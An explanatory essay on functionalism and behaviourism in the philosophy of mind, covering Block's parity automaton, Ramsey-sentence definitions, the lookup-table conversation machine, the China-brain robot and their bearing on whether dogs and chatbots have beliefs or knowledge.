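# Functionalism and Whether Behaviour Can Show That Animals and AI Systems Have Beliefs and Knowledge

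## What functionalism says and how it differs from behaviourism

Functionalism is the theory in the philosophy of mind that a mental state is a belief, a desire or a pain because of its causal role among inputs, outputs and other mental states. Whether neurons or circuits play that role makes no difference in itself. The theory took its modern form in the second half of the twentieth century, partly in reaction to behaviourism, the view that to have a mental state is to be disposed to behave in certain ways given certain stimuli. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, contemporary discussion of belief in the philosophy of mind took shape when functionalism arrived. The American philosopher Ned Block, one of the theory's chief critics, also wrote some of its clearest expositions, in which he points to what he takes to be its weaknesses.

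A dog goes to the front door shortly before six every weekday and waits there until its owner comes home. A user asks a chatbot for the capital of Australia, and it answers "Canberra". Most people would say that the dog believes its owner is about to arrive and that the chatbot knows the capital, though the evening light may only set off a habit in the dog, and the chatbot may only produce the word that most often follows such questions in its training text. The behaviour so far fits both explanations. Whether more behaviour could ever show which is right depends partly on what a belief is, and functionalism and behaviourism answer that question differently.

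The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on belief describes it as, roughly, the attitude we have when we take something to be the case. Belief need not involve reflection or doubt. People believe that they have heads, for example, though they rarely think about it. In this report, a belief is a state that represents things as being a certain way and combines with desires to guide action. A desire is a state that inclines its subject towards bringing something about. Knowledge is at least true belief that is not a lucky guess, though accounts differ on what else it requires. Someone who believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia does not know this, because it is false, and someone who picks Canberra at random does not know that it is the capital, because they were only lucky.

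### Behaviourism and the ice-cream cone

Two different groups are called behaviourists. Psychologists such as John Watson and B. F. Skinner tried to explain what people and animals do by lawlike tendencies to respond to stimuli, without appealing to inner states. Philosophers such as Gilbert Ryle held a thesis about what mental words mean, which is usually called analytical or logical behaviourism. On this view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on behaviourism, to attribute a belief to someone is to characterise what he might do in particular situations, not to say that he is in some internal state. Only the philosophers' version competes with functionalism over what a belief is.

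In *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), Block states behaviourism as a set of conditionals. A system desires a goal G if and only if a certain set of statements of the form "It will emit O given I" is true of it, where I is an input and O an output. The set may be infinite. A behaviourist would offer a similar list for the dog's belief that its owner is coming. If a key turns in the lock, the dog will stand up; if someone calls from the kitchen, it will look round and stay where it is; and so on. Having the belief would consist only in such a list being true of the dog.

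The standard objection to behaviourism goes back to 1957, when Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach each published it. *What Is Functionalism?* (Block 2007, first published in 1980) illustrates it with the desire for ice cream. The behaviourist wants to identify this desire with dispositions such as reaching for an ice-cream cone when someone offers one, other things being equal. But a person who wants ice cream will reach for the cone only if he recognises it as ice cream and doesn't mistake it for, say, a tube of axle grease. He must also have no stronger conflicting desire, such as a desire to lose weight. "Other things being equal" therefore stands in for further beliefs and desires, which the behaviourist can't use in the definition because behaviour was supposed to define them too.

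A belief alone also does not determine how someone will behave. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives the example of Gene, who believes that it is going to rain but takes neither raincoat nor umbrella because he enjoys singing in the rain. In *What Psychological States are Not*, Block and Fodor (1972) argue on empirical grounds that it is extremely unlikely that each type of mental state has its own distinctive behaviour, because what an organism does at a given time depends in a very complicated way on its beliefs and desires together with its current sensory inputs and memories.

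The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined perfect actors who are in pain but whose settled dispositions are exactly those of people who are not, and critics of behaviourism often make the same point with stoical "Spartans". *Spartans, strawmen, and symptoms* replies on behaviourists' behalf that few of them ever claimed that everybody in a given state behaves in the same obvious way. They claimed only that being in one state of mind rather than another makes some discoverable difference to a person's dispositions. This correction is fair and answers the crudest version of the objection, but it does not seem to help with the ice cream example. The difference that a desire for ice cream makes to someone's dispositions varies with what else he believes and wants, so anyone who tries to state the difference has to mention those other states again.

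A second objection is that, if behaviourism is true, mental states cannot cause the behaviour they are supposed to explain. People ordinarily suppose that a man glares at his rival because he feels jealous. But as Braddon-Mitchell (1998) points out in *Behaviourism, analytic*, if feeling jealous just is the tendency to glare and so on, the jealousy cannot cause that pattern of behaviour, since nothing causes itself. Ryle accepted something close to this. He compared mental states to brittleness, which he took to be simply the fact that a thing breaks easily, not a condition inside it that makes it break. On this view, saying that the dog at the door is waiting because it believes its owner is coming would not give a cause of the waiting.

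### The parity automaton

Functionalists change the behaviourist's conditionals by replacing "inputs" with "inputs and mental states", and "dispositions to act" with "dispositions to act and to have further mental states". They also treat mental states as real causes. These changes add requirements on what goes on inside the system, which behaviourists had excluded. Block nonetheless remarks that one can see functionalism as a new incarnation of behaviourism.

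Some concepts in other subjects also pick out things by their jobs. A carburettor is whatever mixes fuel and air in an internal combustion engine, and a kidney is an organ that filters the blood and keeps certain chemicals in balance. *What is functionalism?* (Block, 1996), an encyclopedia entry with the same title as the 1980 essay, illustrates the sort of job relevant to the mind with a simple machine. The machine keeps track of whether it has received an odd or even number of 1s. It has two internal states, S1 and S2, and starts in S1.

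| Input | Machine in S1 | Machine in S2 |
|---|---|---|
| "1" | outputs "Odd" and goes to S2 | outputs "Even" and goes to S1 |

Given three 1s in a row, the machine outputs "Odd", "Even", "Odd", and ends up in S2. (Block also prints a version that accepts 0s. As printed, that version outputs "Even" after a 1 followed by a 0, which is wrong, so the one-input machine is the better one to think with.)

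Now suppose someone asks what S1 is. Nothing in the table mentions wires or cogs, and nothing needs to. S1 is the state in which a 1 produces "Odd" and a move to S2, and S2 is the state in which a 1 produces "Even" and a move back. That looks circular, because each state comes into the description of the other. The way out is to define both at once:

x is in S1 if and only if ∃P∃Q[x has P & (whenever x has P, a "1" makes it output "Odd" and switch to Q) & (whenever x has Q, a "1" makes it output "Even" and switch to P)]

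x stands for the machine, and P and Q are variables that range over properties a machine might have. The symbol ∃P means "there is a property P such that", and & means "and". The formula means that the machine has one of two properties related in the way the table describes, and that it is the one that goes with "Odd". The right-hand side contains only logical vocabulary and words for inputs, outputs and transitions, not the names "S1" and "S2", so the table completely fixes the nature of S1. Without "Odd" and "Even" in the formula, P and Q would be interchangeable, and nothing would distinguish S1 from S2.

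### Defining pain, and then belief

Functionalists propose to treat mental states in the same way. They begin with a psychological theory that states how mental states, inputs and outputs cause one another. Block's toy theory, which he cheerfully describes as moronic, is that sitting on a tack causes pain, and that pain causes anxiety and saying "ouch". The definition that comes out of it is:

x is in pain if and only if ∃P∃Q[x has P & (sitting on tacks produces P) & (P produces Q) & (P produces the word "ouch")]

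P replaces "pain" and Q replaces "anxiety". On this theory, to be in pain is to be in a state that is caused by tacks and causes "ouch" and some other state.

A serious theory would contain many more mental terms. Call the theory T, suppose that it has n mental terms, and suppose that "pain" is the seventeenth. The recipe is to write T as one long sentence, replace every mental term with a variable, put "there is a property" in front for each variable, and add that x has the property in seventeenth place:

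x is in pain if and only if ∃F₁…∃Fₙ[T(F₁…Fₙ, i₁…, o₁…) & x has F₁₇]

The variables F₁ to Fₙ replace the n mental terms. The terms i₁ and so on name the sensory inputs, and o₁ and so on name the behavioural outputs. These terms stay in place as ordinary words. The expression T(…) stands for everything the theory claims about how all these items cause one another. Without its final clause, the sentence is called the Ramsey sentence of the theory, after Frank Ramsey. David Lewis adapted the technique to the mind. The technique defines all the theory's mental states together and ties them to the world only at the inputs and outputs.

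The same method shows how a functionalist deals with Gene and his umbrella. On an equally simplistic theory of beliefs about rain, hearing a forecast of rain causes a belief B, getting soaked causes a desire D to stay dry, and B and D together cause the taking of an umbrella. The belief that it will rain is then whichever state has the role of B in a pair of states with these connections. Gene can be in B without being in D, so he can believe that it will rain and still leave the umbrella in the stand. The belief is still connected with taking an umbrella, but only in combination with the desire.

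Real beliefs are too numerous to list, which complicates the functionalist account. Block and Fodor point out that the series starting with the beliefs that 1 + 1 = 2 and that 2 + 2 = 4 seems to have no end, apart from limits of memory and lifespan. Beliefs also have structure. The belief that John loves Mary and the belief that Mary loves John concern the same people and the same relation, and a theory that gave each belief its own unrelated variable would miss this. So functionalists need a way to generate the roles of particular beliefs from parts. One proposal, which Jerry Fodor defended, is that thinkers have a "language of thought", a system of inner symbols with a grammar. Others reject this proposal, and functionalism does not require it.

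As it stands, the recipe does not work for knowledge. Block imagines a newly created cell-for-cell duplicate of a person who remembers his bar mitzvah. The duplicate has the same functional organisation but does not remember a bar mitzvah, because it never had one. Like "remember", "know" is a success verb, so whether it applies depends partly on how things are, or were, outside the subject. Some beliefs may raise a similar difficulty. If Putnam is right that having beliefs about water requires some causal connection with water, a duplicate on a planet with a different but similar liquid would not share them. Block therefore restricts functionalism to what he calls narrow states, whose conditions lie, in some sense, within the person. On that reading, functionalism could at most explain what it takes for the chatbot to be in a belief-like state about Canberra, and whether that state amounts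 to knowledge would depend on further facts.

Block thinks the recipe has a deeper weakness, because it seems easy to conceive of something that has the causal property in the definition but is not in pain. A simple device with artificial skin, a brow that wrinkles and a recording of "ouch" could satisfy a toy theory like the one above without feeling anything. A functionalist will answer that a better theory would exclude the device, but Block doubts that any theory could do this for felt qualities. He is more open to functionalism about beliefs. He finds it hard to see how two people could have the same functional organisation if one believes p and disbelieves q while the other believes q and disbelieves p. So a reader can accept much of Block's case against functionalism about pain and still take functionalism about belief seriously.

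### What can play the role

The realization of a functional state in a particular creature or machine is the physical state that plays its functional role there. The position of a gear might realize S1 in one parity machine, and a voltage might realize it in another. S1 itself is what philosophers call a second-order property, the property of having some other property that stands in the right causal relations. Conversely, a single type of transistor can do different jobs in different machines and so realize different functional states.

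Functionalism bears most directly on animals and computers through its claim that different physical systems can have the same mental states. If pain were identical with a type of human brain state, creatures without that brain state could not be in pain. Block and Fodor give reasons to expect the same psychology in different physical systems. After early brain injury, for example, right-handed people can come to process language in the right hemisphere, so a function can move to another structure even within a single species. Evolution often arrives at similar solutions by different physiological means, and it may have done so with minds. It also seems likely that for any correlation between a mental state and a brain state, engineers could build a machine with a similar psychology and a different physical makeup. Block and Fodor recognise that these reasons make their view plausible but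 do not prove it, and nobody had built such a machine when they wrote. Functionalism implies that being made of silicon does not prevent a system from having beliefs, but it does not settle whether any silicon system has the right organisation.

Multiple realization could make the theory too easy to satisfy. Block's example is a bucket of water. Suppose someone shouts "one" at the bucket, waits, and shouts "one" again. We label the arrangement of the water at the first shout "S1" and the heat that the bucket gives off or absorbs at that moment "Odd". At the second shout, we label the arrangement "S2" and the heat "Even". The bucket has now gone through the sequence in the table. If matching labels to events were enough, the bucket would be a parity detector, and with enough labels it could be nearly anything.

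The mistake is to check the table only against what happened. A machine table is a set of conditionals that cover every combination of state and input, including those that never come up. A system therefore realizes S1 only if certain counterfactuals are also true, such as that it would have output "Even" and returned to S1 if it had been in S2 when the 1 arrived. The bucket does not meet this requirement. If the water had been in the second arrangement at the first shout, we would have no reason to expect the heat labelled "Even", and if nobody had shouted, the water would have kept changing in much the same way. The requirement matters for the chatbot too. One correct answer about Canberra is compatible with many possible internal organisations, and which of them the chatbot has depends on what it would have answered to other questions and what internal changes would have led to those answers.

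### Common sense or science

This method of definition leaves open which theory T to use. Conceptual functionalists take the defining roles from common-sense psychology, the generalisations that nearly everybody accepts, such as that people who see rain tend to believe it is raining, and that thirsty people tend to drink if they think there is water available. Lewis said that the theory should include only platitudes that are common knowledge. Psychofunctionalists (Block's term) take the roles from scientific psychology instead. They claim to identify what the word "belief" in fact applies to, but not to capture what people ordinarily mean by it.

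An animal might have a belief according to conceptual functionalism but not according to psychofunctionalism. The common-sense requirements for belief are fairly modest. If sights, sounds or the time of day put the dog into a state that combines with its wish to greet its owner and sends it to the door, the dog probably has a belief by that standard. A scientific theory might add details about how beliefs are stored, how new evidence revises them, and which inferences they enter into, and the dog's state might match those details poorly or not at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that psychofunctionalism therefore risks "chauvinism", Block's term for withholding mental states from creatures that have them. It could exclude creatures whose inner states share the rough causal pattern of ours but not the finer details. Some psychofunctionalists accept this and say that only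 creatures with a similar psychology should count as having the same states. Conceptual functionalism risks the opposite fault, "liberalism", which is granting mental states to things that lack them. Block's example is the economy of Bolivia, which a wealthy eccentric might manipulate until it fit a sufficiently abstract pattern.

Philosophers still disagree about this in the case of belief. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Against dispositionalism*, criticise Eric Schwitzgebel's account, on which believing something means fitting a characteristic profile of dispositions closely enough. They defend a psychofunctional theory instead, on which beliefs are inner representations whose roles cognitive science discovers. The dispute affects what researchers need to find when they study animals or chatbots. A good match with the dispositions of a believer would be strong evidence of belief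 on Schwitzgebel's view, but on the psychofunctional view the main question would remain open until something was known about the representations.

### "Damn" and "darn"

One difficulty affects every version of functionalism and is especially awkward for claims about other species. Block and Fodor introduced it with two people who differ in one small respect. When they stub their toes, one is most likely to say "damn" and the other "darn". If a state's outputs help to define it, their pains are different types of state.

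The problem gets worse because a difference in one state makes other states different too. Suppose a second parity machine is exactly like the first except that it outputs "Not odd" where the first outputs "Even". Its S2 is then a different state from the original S2. The original S1 is defined partly by leading to the original S2, so the second machine's S1 is also a different state, even though it still outputs "Odd". In a larger machine, the difference spreads to every state that can lead to the changed one. Block and Fodor conclude that if every state can lead to every other by some route, two such automata share either all their states or none. For people, this means that speakers of "damn" and "darn" would differ in their pains, their desires to avoid pain, the beliefs that interact with those desires, and eventually nearly all their mental states.

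The dog differs from its owner much more than saying "damn" differs from saying "darn". Its expectation at the door does not lead it to put the kettle on or wonder about the trains. By the strict standard, the dog cannot share the belief that a human being would have in its place, and neither can the chatbot, whose outputs are words on a screen. But the standard is at fault, because it also implies that no two people share a belief, so this result is not a good argument against animal or machine belief.

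Functionalists such as Lewis and Sydney Shoemaker reply that a creature need only realize the theory approximately, or realize the portion of it that defines the state in question. Some such reply must be right if functionalism is to apply to animals, but there is no agreement on how close the approximation must be or which portion counts. Block and Fodor took their argument to show only that mental states are not the individual states of a machine table. They allowed that mental states might correspond to some more abstract property of the whole organisation. For the dog, this suggests that whether it believes its owner is coming may have no sharp answer until someone specifies which connections matter. These might include that the state responds to evidence, or that it would combine with different desires to produce different actions.

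### What behaviour is, and what it is evidence of

The dispute between behaviourists and functionalists involves two kinds of claim about behaviour that are easily confused. Constitutive claims are about what having a belief consists in, while evidential claims are about what gives us good reason to think that a belief is present. Behaviourists make the constitutive claim that to have a belief is to have the relevant dispositions to behave. Almost everyone accepts the evidential claim that behaviour is a guide to what others believe, but it does not support the constitutive one. In *Behaviorism Re-Refuted*, Colin McGinn imagines blind psychologists who find that crude EEG recordings of brain activity, read in Braille, tell them more about other people's minds than listening to or touching them does. These psychologists would not be tempted to identify the mind with behaviour. Sighted people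 judge minds mostly by watching what others do, but that is a contingent fact about how they find out.

On a functionalist view, behaviour is mainly evidence of an inner organisation. Functional definitions do include outputs, so a belief is partly a tendency to produce certain behaviour, given certain other states. The rest of the definition concerns how internal states cause one another. A system could therefore satisfy every one of the behaviourist's conditionals and still lack the belief. Functionalists consider this an advantage of their view, and accuse behaviourists of liberalism for attributing minds on the basis of input and output alone. Block agrees, but makes the same accusation against functionalists, because their definitions also connect the mental to the physical world only through inputs and outputs.

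Two systems with the same behaviour can therefore differ mentally. Compare the parity automaton with a device that keeps a running total of the 1s it has received and outputs whether the total is odd or even. The two devices give the same outputs for every possible sequence of inputs, so no list of inputs and outputs could distinguish them. Yet the running-total device is in different states after two 1s and after four, while the automaton, which keeps no total, is in the same state both times. Block's lookup-table machine, which converses sensibly by retrieving replies that its programmers stored in advance, raises the same possibility for conversation.

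## Thought experiments about behaviour without a mind

Putnam imagined perfect actors who are in pain but not disposed to show it. If such people are possible, no behavioural disposition is necessary for pain. If there could also be perfect pretenders, who feel nothing but have every tendency to wince and complain, then it seems that no behavioural disposition is sufficient for pain either.

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block points out that only half of the case against behaviourism about pain carries over to intelligence, by which he means the possession of thought or reason. Intelligent behaviour is not necessary for intelligence, since an intelligent machine might not be disposed to act intelligently if, for instance, it believed that doing so was against its interests. It is harder to show that intelligent behaviour is not sufficient. Someone who feels no pain can still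 produce pain behaviour out of an overwhelming desire to seem to be in pain. But it is hard to see how something with no intelligence could seem intelligent whatever anybody said to it, because keeping up the pretence would apparently take intelligence. Paralysed people and brains in vats, the other usual counterexamples, also show only that the behaviour is not necessary. These objections leave open whether the right behaviour is sufficient for intelligence, and Block set out to show that it is not.

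### From passing a test to having a capacity

The behaviourist view that he attacks grew out of the Turing test. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing described a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, Turing thought the question of whether machines can think was "too meaningless" to discuss, and preferred to ask whether a machine could do well in this game.

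The crudest way to define intelligence using the Turing test is to say that being intelligent is passing the test. The test could then never be wrong, so a machine that failed for an irrelevant reason would count as unintelligent, and one that passed by luck would count as intelligent. It is better to define intelligence as a disposition to pass, since a machine can have that disposition and still fail on a given day.

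This still leaves too much to the judge. A perceptive judge might reject a machine that does think because its style seems mechanical, and a gullible one might accept a program that doesn't. Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychiatrist, searched what people typed for key words from a ranked list and returned stock responses. Given "My father is afraid of everybody", it used a "father" response, because "father" ranked above "everybody". Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to the program privately. *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*, a later textbook chapter by Block, reports that five of the ten judges in a 1991 contest classified a version of ELIZA as human. The contest was lenient. The judges knew little about computers, and Block, who was a referee, admits that the referees failed to enforce the rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia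 of Philosophy rightly notes that Turing's test requires success over many trials against interrogators who know that one of the two parties they are questioning is a machine, but it would still be odd if whether a machine thinks depended on how easily people are fooled.

Block therefore removes the judge. He grants, for the sake of argument, that behaviourists can define a "sensible" reply without using mental terms, though he considers this an enormous concession. Intelligence is then defined as the disposition to give sensible replies to any sequence of remarks, including remarks that no interrogator thinks of.

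The last change replaces dispositions with capacities. A disposition consists, roughly, of conditionals from inputs to outputs. The conditionals for a capacity also include internal conditions, as in "if the system is in state s and input i occurs, output o follows". The state s might include working nerves and a wish to cooperate, as long as the behaviourist can describe these in physiological terms. A paralysed thinker and a clever person who plays dumb both keep the capacity to reply sensibly, although neither is disposed to do so. Block calls the result the neo-Turing Test conception of intelligence, and he thinks it avoids all the standard objections to behaviourism.

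His own view, psychologism, is that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal processing that produces it. Two systems could be alike in everything they do, would do and could do, yet one could be fully intelligent and the other not at all.

### The lookup-table machine

Block describes a machine that can converse sensibly but, in his view, obviously does not think. The number of strings of sentences a person could type in an hour is vast but finite, because typing speed is limited and a keyboard has finitely many keys. A large team of programmers goes through all these strings and keeps only those that read as a conversation in which the second party makes sense. To make the replies convincing, the programmers give the second party a definite personality, such as that of Block's Aunt Bertha. They then store the remaining strings in a machine that can only search the list.

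McDermott (2013), *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, replies to Block and works through a sample conversation. The judge types "It's so sunny today". The machine finds all the stored strings that begin with this sentence, picks one at random and types its second sentence, which complains that the forecast was for rain. The judge admits to having lied. The machine finds the strings that begin with the three sentences so far, picks one and types its fourth sentence, a joke about having passed the first part of the test. If the judge then asks what test it means, the machine looks for strings that begin with all five sentences and types the sixth sentence of one of them. The machine produces the joke, which seems quick-witted, only by matching one string of characters against another.

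A second version stores the conversations as a branching tree. The programmers write one reply to each opening remark a judge might make. Under each reply they list every remark the judge might make next, write one reply to each, and continue until the tree covers an hour of conversation. The machine then follows the branch that matches what the judge types. McDermott observes that judges must not compare their conversations, because this version always gives the same replies to the same remarks. The tree must also store how long each reply should take, since Aunt Bertha should take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702.

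If the programmers have done their work properly, the machine can reply sensibly to anything, so it is intelligent according to the neo-Turing Test conception. But Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", and that all the intelligence in its replies is the programmers'. If he is right, the capacity to converse sensibly is not sufficient for intelligence.

The argument does not depend on language. Imagine Martians whose eyes work like film cameras and send the brain a series of pictures made of black and white dots. Having such eyes would be no reason to deny that they are intelligent. But only finitely many series of such pictures are possible in a given period, so programmers could in principle list them all and store a movement for each. The same method could give a robot every behavioural capacity that a person has. It could also produce a mechanical dog that used only such a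 list to wait at the door at the right times and do whatever else a real dog would do.

Psychologism allows intelligent creatures to process information differently from us. Block imagines Martians whose conversation and films we enjoy but whose psychology rests on quite different engineering choices, and he thinks it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent. He excludes one kind of processing, a very simple search through an enormous memory.

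### Whose intelligence, and for how long?

One objection to this argument is that if the lookup-table machine merely displays its programmers' intelligence, perhaps every artificial system does. Block replies that programmers could give a machine general methods for learning and solving problems, and what it then worked out would be its own achievement, just as our intelligence is our own although our parents helped to produce it. But when the lookup-table machine makes a pun, someone on the team had already thought of that pun as a reply to that exact conversation.

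Block compares the machine with a man called Jones who plays chess against two grandmasters at once, using each one's moves against the other. His play is brilliant, but once we know the method it gives us no reason to think him a good player. Block uses the example to answer the charge that he is giving "intelligent" a new meaning, since a performance can already mislead in this way under the ordinary concept. He adds in a note that the basic problem is the simplicity of the machine's processing, not the copying. A lookup-table machine that came into existence by cosmic accident would copy nobody, but its processing would be just as simple, so it would be just as unintelligent.

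Hanoch Ben-Yami replied in *Behaviorism and Psychologism* (2005) that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processing, shows that it lacks intelligence. One could develop this point by noting that the machine's remarks do not vary with what they are about. A person who says it is raining has usually seen or heard rain, whereas the machine will type the same words in any weather. If this is why it lacks intelligence, an observer could find that out without opening the machine. Block can partly answer this objection, because he allows the programmers to imitate someone who has been cut off from events for years, like Robinson Crusoe. He can answer it better with his robot, whose table includes sensory inputs, so that its remarks about rain would depend on whether it was raining. Ben-Yami's objection therefore seems stronger against the typing machine than against Block's argument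 in general.

Another objection is that the machine can pass only tests up to the length its programmers prepared for, so a fairer test would last for a random time. Block replies that people have limits too. Few could pass a ninety-year test, and nobody could pass one that lasted five hundred years. The critic can answer that we could go on indefinitely if we had unlimited memory and never lost interest, while the table would still run out. Block agrees that this is an important difference. But anyone who describes it has to distinguish the mechanisms of thought from those of memory and motivation. Behaviourists aren't entitled to talk about such mechanisms, so the difference doesn't help them, though a functionalist could use it.

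The philosopher Daniel Dennett pressed the most interesting proposal when Block presented an earlier version of the paper. It was that intelligence may be the capacity to give sensible replies by means that avoid an exponential explosion, in which each further step in a task multiplies the work, perhaps by ten. On this definition, the table would not be intelligent. Artificial intelligence researchers had long worried about such explosions in search, and Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two pioneers of the field, held that the task of intelligence is to avert them.

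Block mainly replies that anyone who adopts this proposal has accepted psychologism, the view he is defending, because a condition on how a system arrives at its replies is a condition on its internal processing. He also thinks that "avoid" is ambiguous. If it means postponing the combinatorial explosion for long enough, some version of his machine might qualify. If it means avoiding the explosion altogether, human beings might not qualify, because our methods may work only on problems of manageable size.

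Block adds another case, a computer that calculates the path of every particle in your body and moves a robot accordingly. These calculations need not involve exponential search, so the machine would satisfy the amended definition, but Block suspects that it would not be thinking. This is his weakest reply, because many people would say that such a detailed simulation does think, and Block admits that he has only sketched an argument against them.

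### A table too large to exist

The machine is also impossibly big, as Block knows. The psychologist George Miller had estimated that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words. Block supposes, quite arbitrarily as he says, that 10¹⁵ of these are meaningful, and that an hour's conversation takes 100 sentences. That makes

(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰

strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. The tree version would be smaller, because it stores only one reply to each remark and so only the judge's remarks multiply. But if the judge contributes fifty of the hundred sentences, there are still (10¹⁵)⁵⁰ = 10⁷⁵⁰ branches.

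McDermott lets the judge type up to 500 characters at a time, mostly common words, and calculates that there are about 10³⁶⁷ possible inputs for a single turn. He puts the volume of the observable universe at about 10¹⁸⁵ cubic Planck lengths, and a Planck length is far smaller than any known particle. For fifty exchanges he gives a total of about 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰, although his own figures give 10¹⁸³⁵⁰. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber instead calculated how much information physical space can hold and how fast anything can retrieve it. In a blog post about the result, *…“blockhead” argument…*, he reports that a machine that relied on memorised answers could pass a Turing test lasting no more than a few seconds.

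In 1981 Block was reluctant to concede that the machine was physically impossible. He suggested that matter might be infinitely divisible in some part of the universe, so that the tapes could fit into a space the size of a head. In the later chapter, he says that the machine is logically possible but not physically possible. He thinks logical possibility is enough, because his target is a claim about the concept of intelligence. If being intelligent just is having a certain capacity, then no possible universe contains an unintelligent thing with that capacity, just as none contains a married bachelor.

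That is a good reply to anyone who offers the capacity as a definition, but Turing may not have offered one. The philosophers Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot, whom McDermott quotes, find no sign in Turing's writing that he made any stronger claim than that machines which do well in the game do in fact think. A machine that could exist only under different laws of nature does not refute that claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also interprets Turing as claiming only that success in conversation would give us good grounds for attributing intelligence.

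### Could the table be a mind after all?

Unlike most critics, McDermott does not accept that the lookup-table machine would be unintelligent if it existed. He asks us to assume that some ordinary computer program could accurately model Aunt Bertha's mind, leaving aside whether it would have conscious experience. The program runs in a loop: it reads the judge's remark, works out a reply, updates its store of beliefs and waits for the next remark. It can repeat this loop only a limited number of times in an hour. Software that translates programs into machine code often "unrolls" loops to make them faster, by writing out several rounds one after another instead of returning to the start. McDermott argues that enough steps of this kind would turn the model into the lookup table, a gigantic set of instructions of the form "if the judge has typed this, reply with that".

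No step changes what the program would output during the hour. McDermott sees no plausible point at which the intelligence could disappear, and concludes that if the original model has mental states, so does the table. He also suggests that the comparison with a toaster persuades people because they mistakenly focus on the tiny search procedure and forget the table, which contains all the complexity.

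This argument weakens Block's verdict but does not overturn it. The steps preserve behaviour, but the dispute is about whether anything besides behaviour matters. The lack of a sharp cut-off also does not show that nothing is lost, since a man can go bald one hair at a time. A defender of Block could add that somebody or something has to work out in advance what the model would say in every possible conversation, and that any thinking would happen then.

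An example that McDermott uses for another purpose helps show what the full table may lack. Suppose the judge says that his name is Pradeep and that he will ask about it later. An ordinary program can store the name in one place and look it up there whenever it matters. The table has no such place and instead contains one enormous set of later conversations for Pradeep, another for Fred, and so on. For a functionalist, remembering the name is being in a state that interacts with other states, but the table has only its current position in the tree. McDermott would answer that this position corresponds to a state of the original model, memory included. Whether that correspondence is enough depends on how much internal structure a functional role requires, which functionalists have not settled.

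### What the machine leaves standing

If the lookup table is not intelligent, then the constitutive claim that having intelligence consists in the capacity to behave intelligently is false. This barely affects the evidential claim that intelligent behaviour is evidence of intelligence. The size of the table even gives the evidential claim some support. A table that large could not exist in our universe, so anything that converses sensibly for an hour on whatever topics we choose must be doing something other than looking up whole conversations. This applies to chatbots, whose memories hold far fewer than 10⁷⁵⁰ entries. A chatbot may still have memorised the answer to one familiar question, such as the capital of Australia, so a single correct reply is much weaker evidence than a long and unpredictable exchange.

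Block accepts that performance is evidence of the underlying competence. He also allows that if our best thinkers about thinking judge that something thinks, it is rational to believe them, though they could be wrong. But we can't infer from conversation alone that the processing is of the right kind. A system that doesn't use a complete table could still work in many other ways, including by a large collection of tricks like ELIZA's. McDermott doubts that such tricks could ever pass a serious test, and in 2013 he noted that no program had come close. Language models' later results in such tests belong with the other behavioural evidence about them.

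### A robot run by a population

Functionalists can agree with Block about the lookup-table machine. It gives the right replies but lacks our network of internal states, so on their view it need not have a mind. To challenge functionalism, Block needed a system with the right internal organisation that still seemed to have no mind. He had already described one in *Troubles with Functionalism*.

Block imagines a body that looks like yours from the outside. Inside its hollow head, the nerves from the sense organs end in a bank of lights, and a set of buttons controls the nerves to the muscles. A crowd of little men watches the lights, and a card on the wall shows the system's current state as a letter. Each man has one simple job. One, for example, waits until the card reads "G" and light 17 comes on, then presses button 191 and changes the card to "M". Together, the men carry out every line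 of a machine table that describes you, like the parity automaton's but vastly longer. Since the system has your functional organisation, simple functionalism implies that it has your mental states.

In the more famous version, the population of China replaces the little men. A billion people run the body by two-way radio for an hour, and satellites display the state card to everybody. An hour is long enough, because a system's functional organisation depends on what it would do in response to other inputs as well as on what it does. Some people object that such a system would be too slow to converse with us. Block replies that we might meet intelligent beings whose conversations we could follow only with time-lapse photography, and their slowness would be no reason to deny that they had minds.

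He doubts that the robot has any mental states, and especially that it has qualia, the felt qualities of experiences such as pain. He knows that intuitions of this kind are unreliable, since a lump of grey tissue doesn't look capable of experience either. But we know that brains can support experiences because we have both, and we don't know this about populations with radios. The robot's builders also designed it to copy our winces, which explains its winces better than pain does.

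This last consideration is about evidence, and it could apply to belief too. If engineers build a system to reproduce what people say, its statements are weaker evidence of belief. The same worry applies to chatbots trained on human writing. But this doesn't prove that such systems lack beliefs, because having beliefs may be one way to copy a believer.

### Functionalist replies

One reply is to accept that the robot has a mind. A functionalist might say that if her most valued colleague turned out to be full of little men, she would have no reason to think him less intelligent, because internal differences don't matter unless they affect actual or potential behaviour. Block points out that the lookup-table machine undermines this defence, if the machine really is unintelligent. But a functionalist can instead say that internal differences do matter, and that the robot has a mind because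 its internal organisation is the same as ours. The lookup-table machine doesn't undermine that defence.

William Lycan argued that Block's example misleads us by drawing attention to the parts. If you shrank to the size of a molecule and stood in someone's sensory cortex, the particles bouncing around you would not look like an experience either. Block concedes that this changes his intuitions, so he revises the example to have one little man do all the work. This removes the distracting crowd, but he still doubts that the robot has experiences. The new version offers little to persuade readers who do not share his doubt.

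Putnam tried to exclude such cases by stipulating that a creature that can feel pain cannot be divided into parts that are themselves organised like creatures that can feel pain. Block objects by imagining minute people who fly spaceships in patterns that exactly mimic our elementary particles. If you moved to their region and ate and breathed matter made of these ships, after some years you would consist mainly of tiny crewed ships. Your brain chemistry would work as before, so it is hard to believe that you would have stopped thinking or feeling. A system can therefore have a mind of its own even if it contains other minds, and Putnam's stipulation seems designed only to avoid one awkward example.

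### Liberalism and chauvinism

Block generalises from the robot to a dilemma for functionalism. A theory of the mind is liberal if it attributes minds to things that lack them, and chauvinist if it denies minds to things that have them. Functionalists accused behaviourism of liberalism, and they accused the view that mental states are human brain states of chauvinism. Block argues that functionalism is also either liberal or chauvinist.

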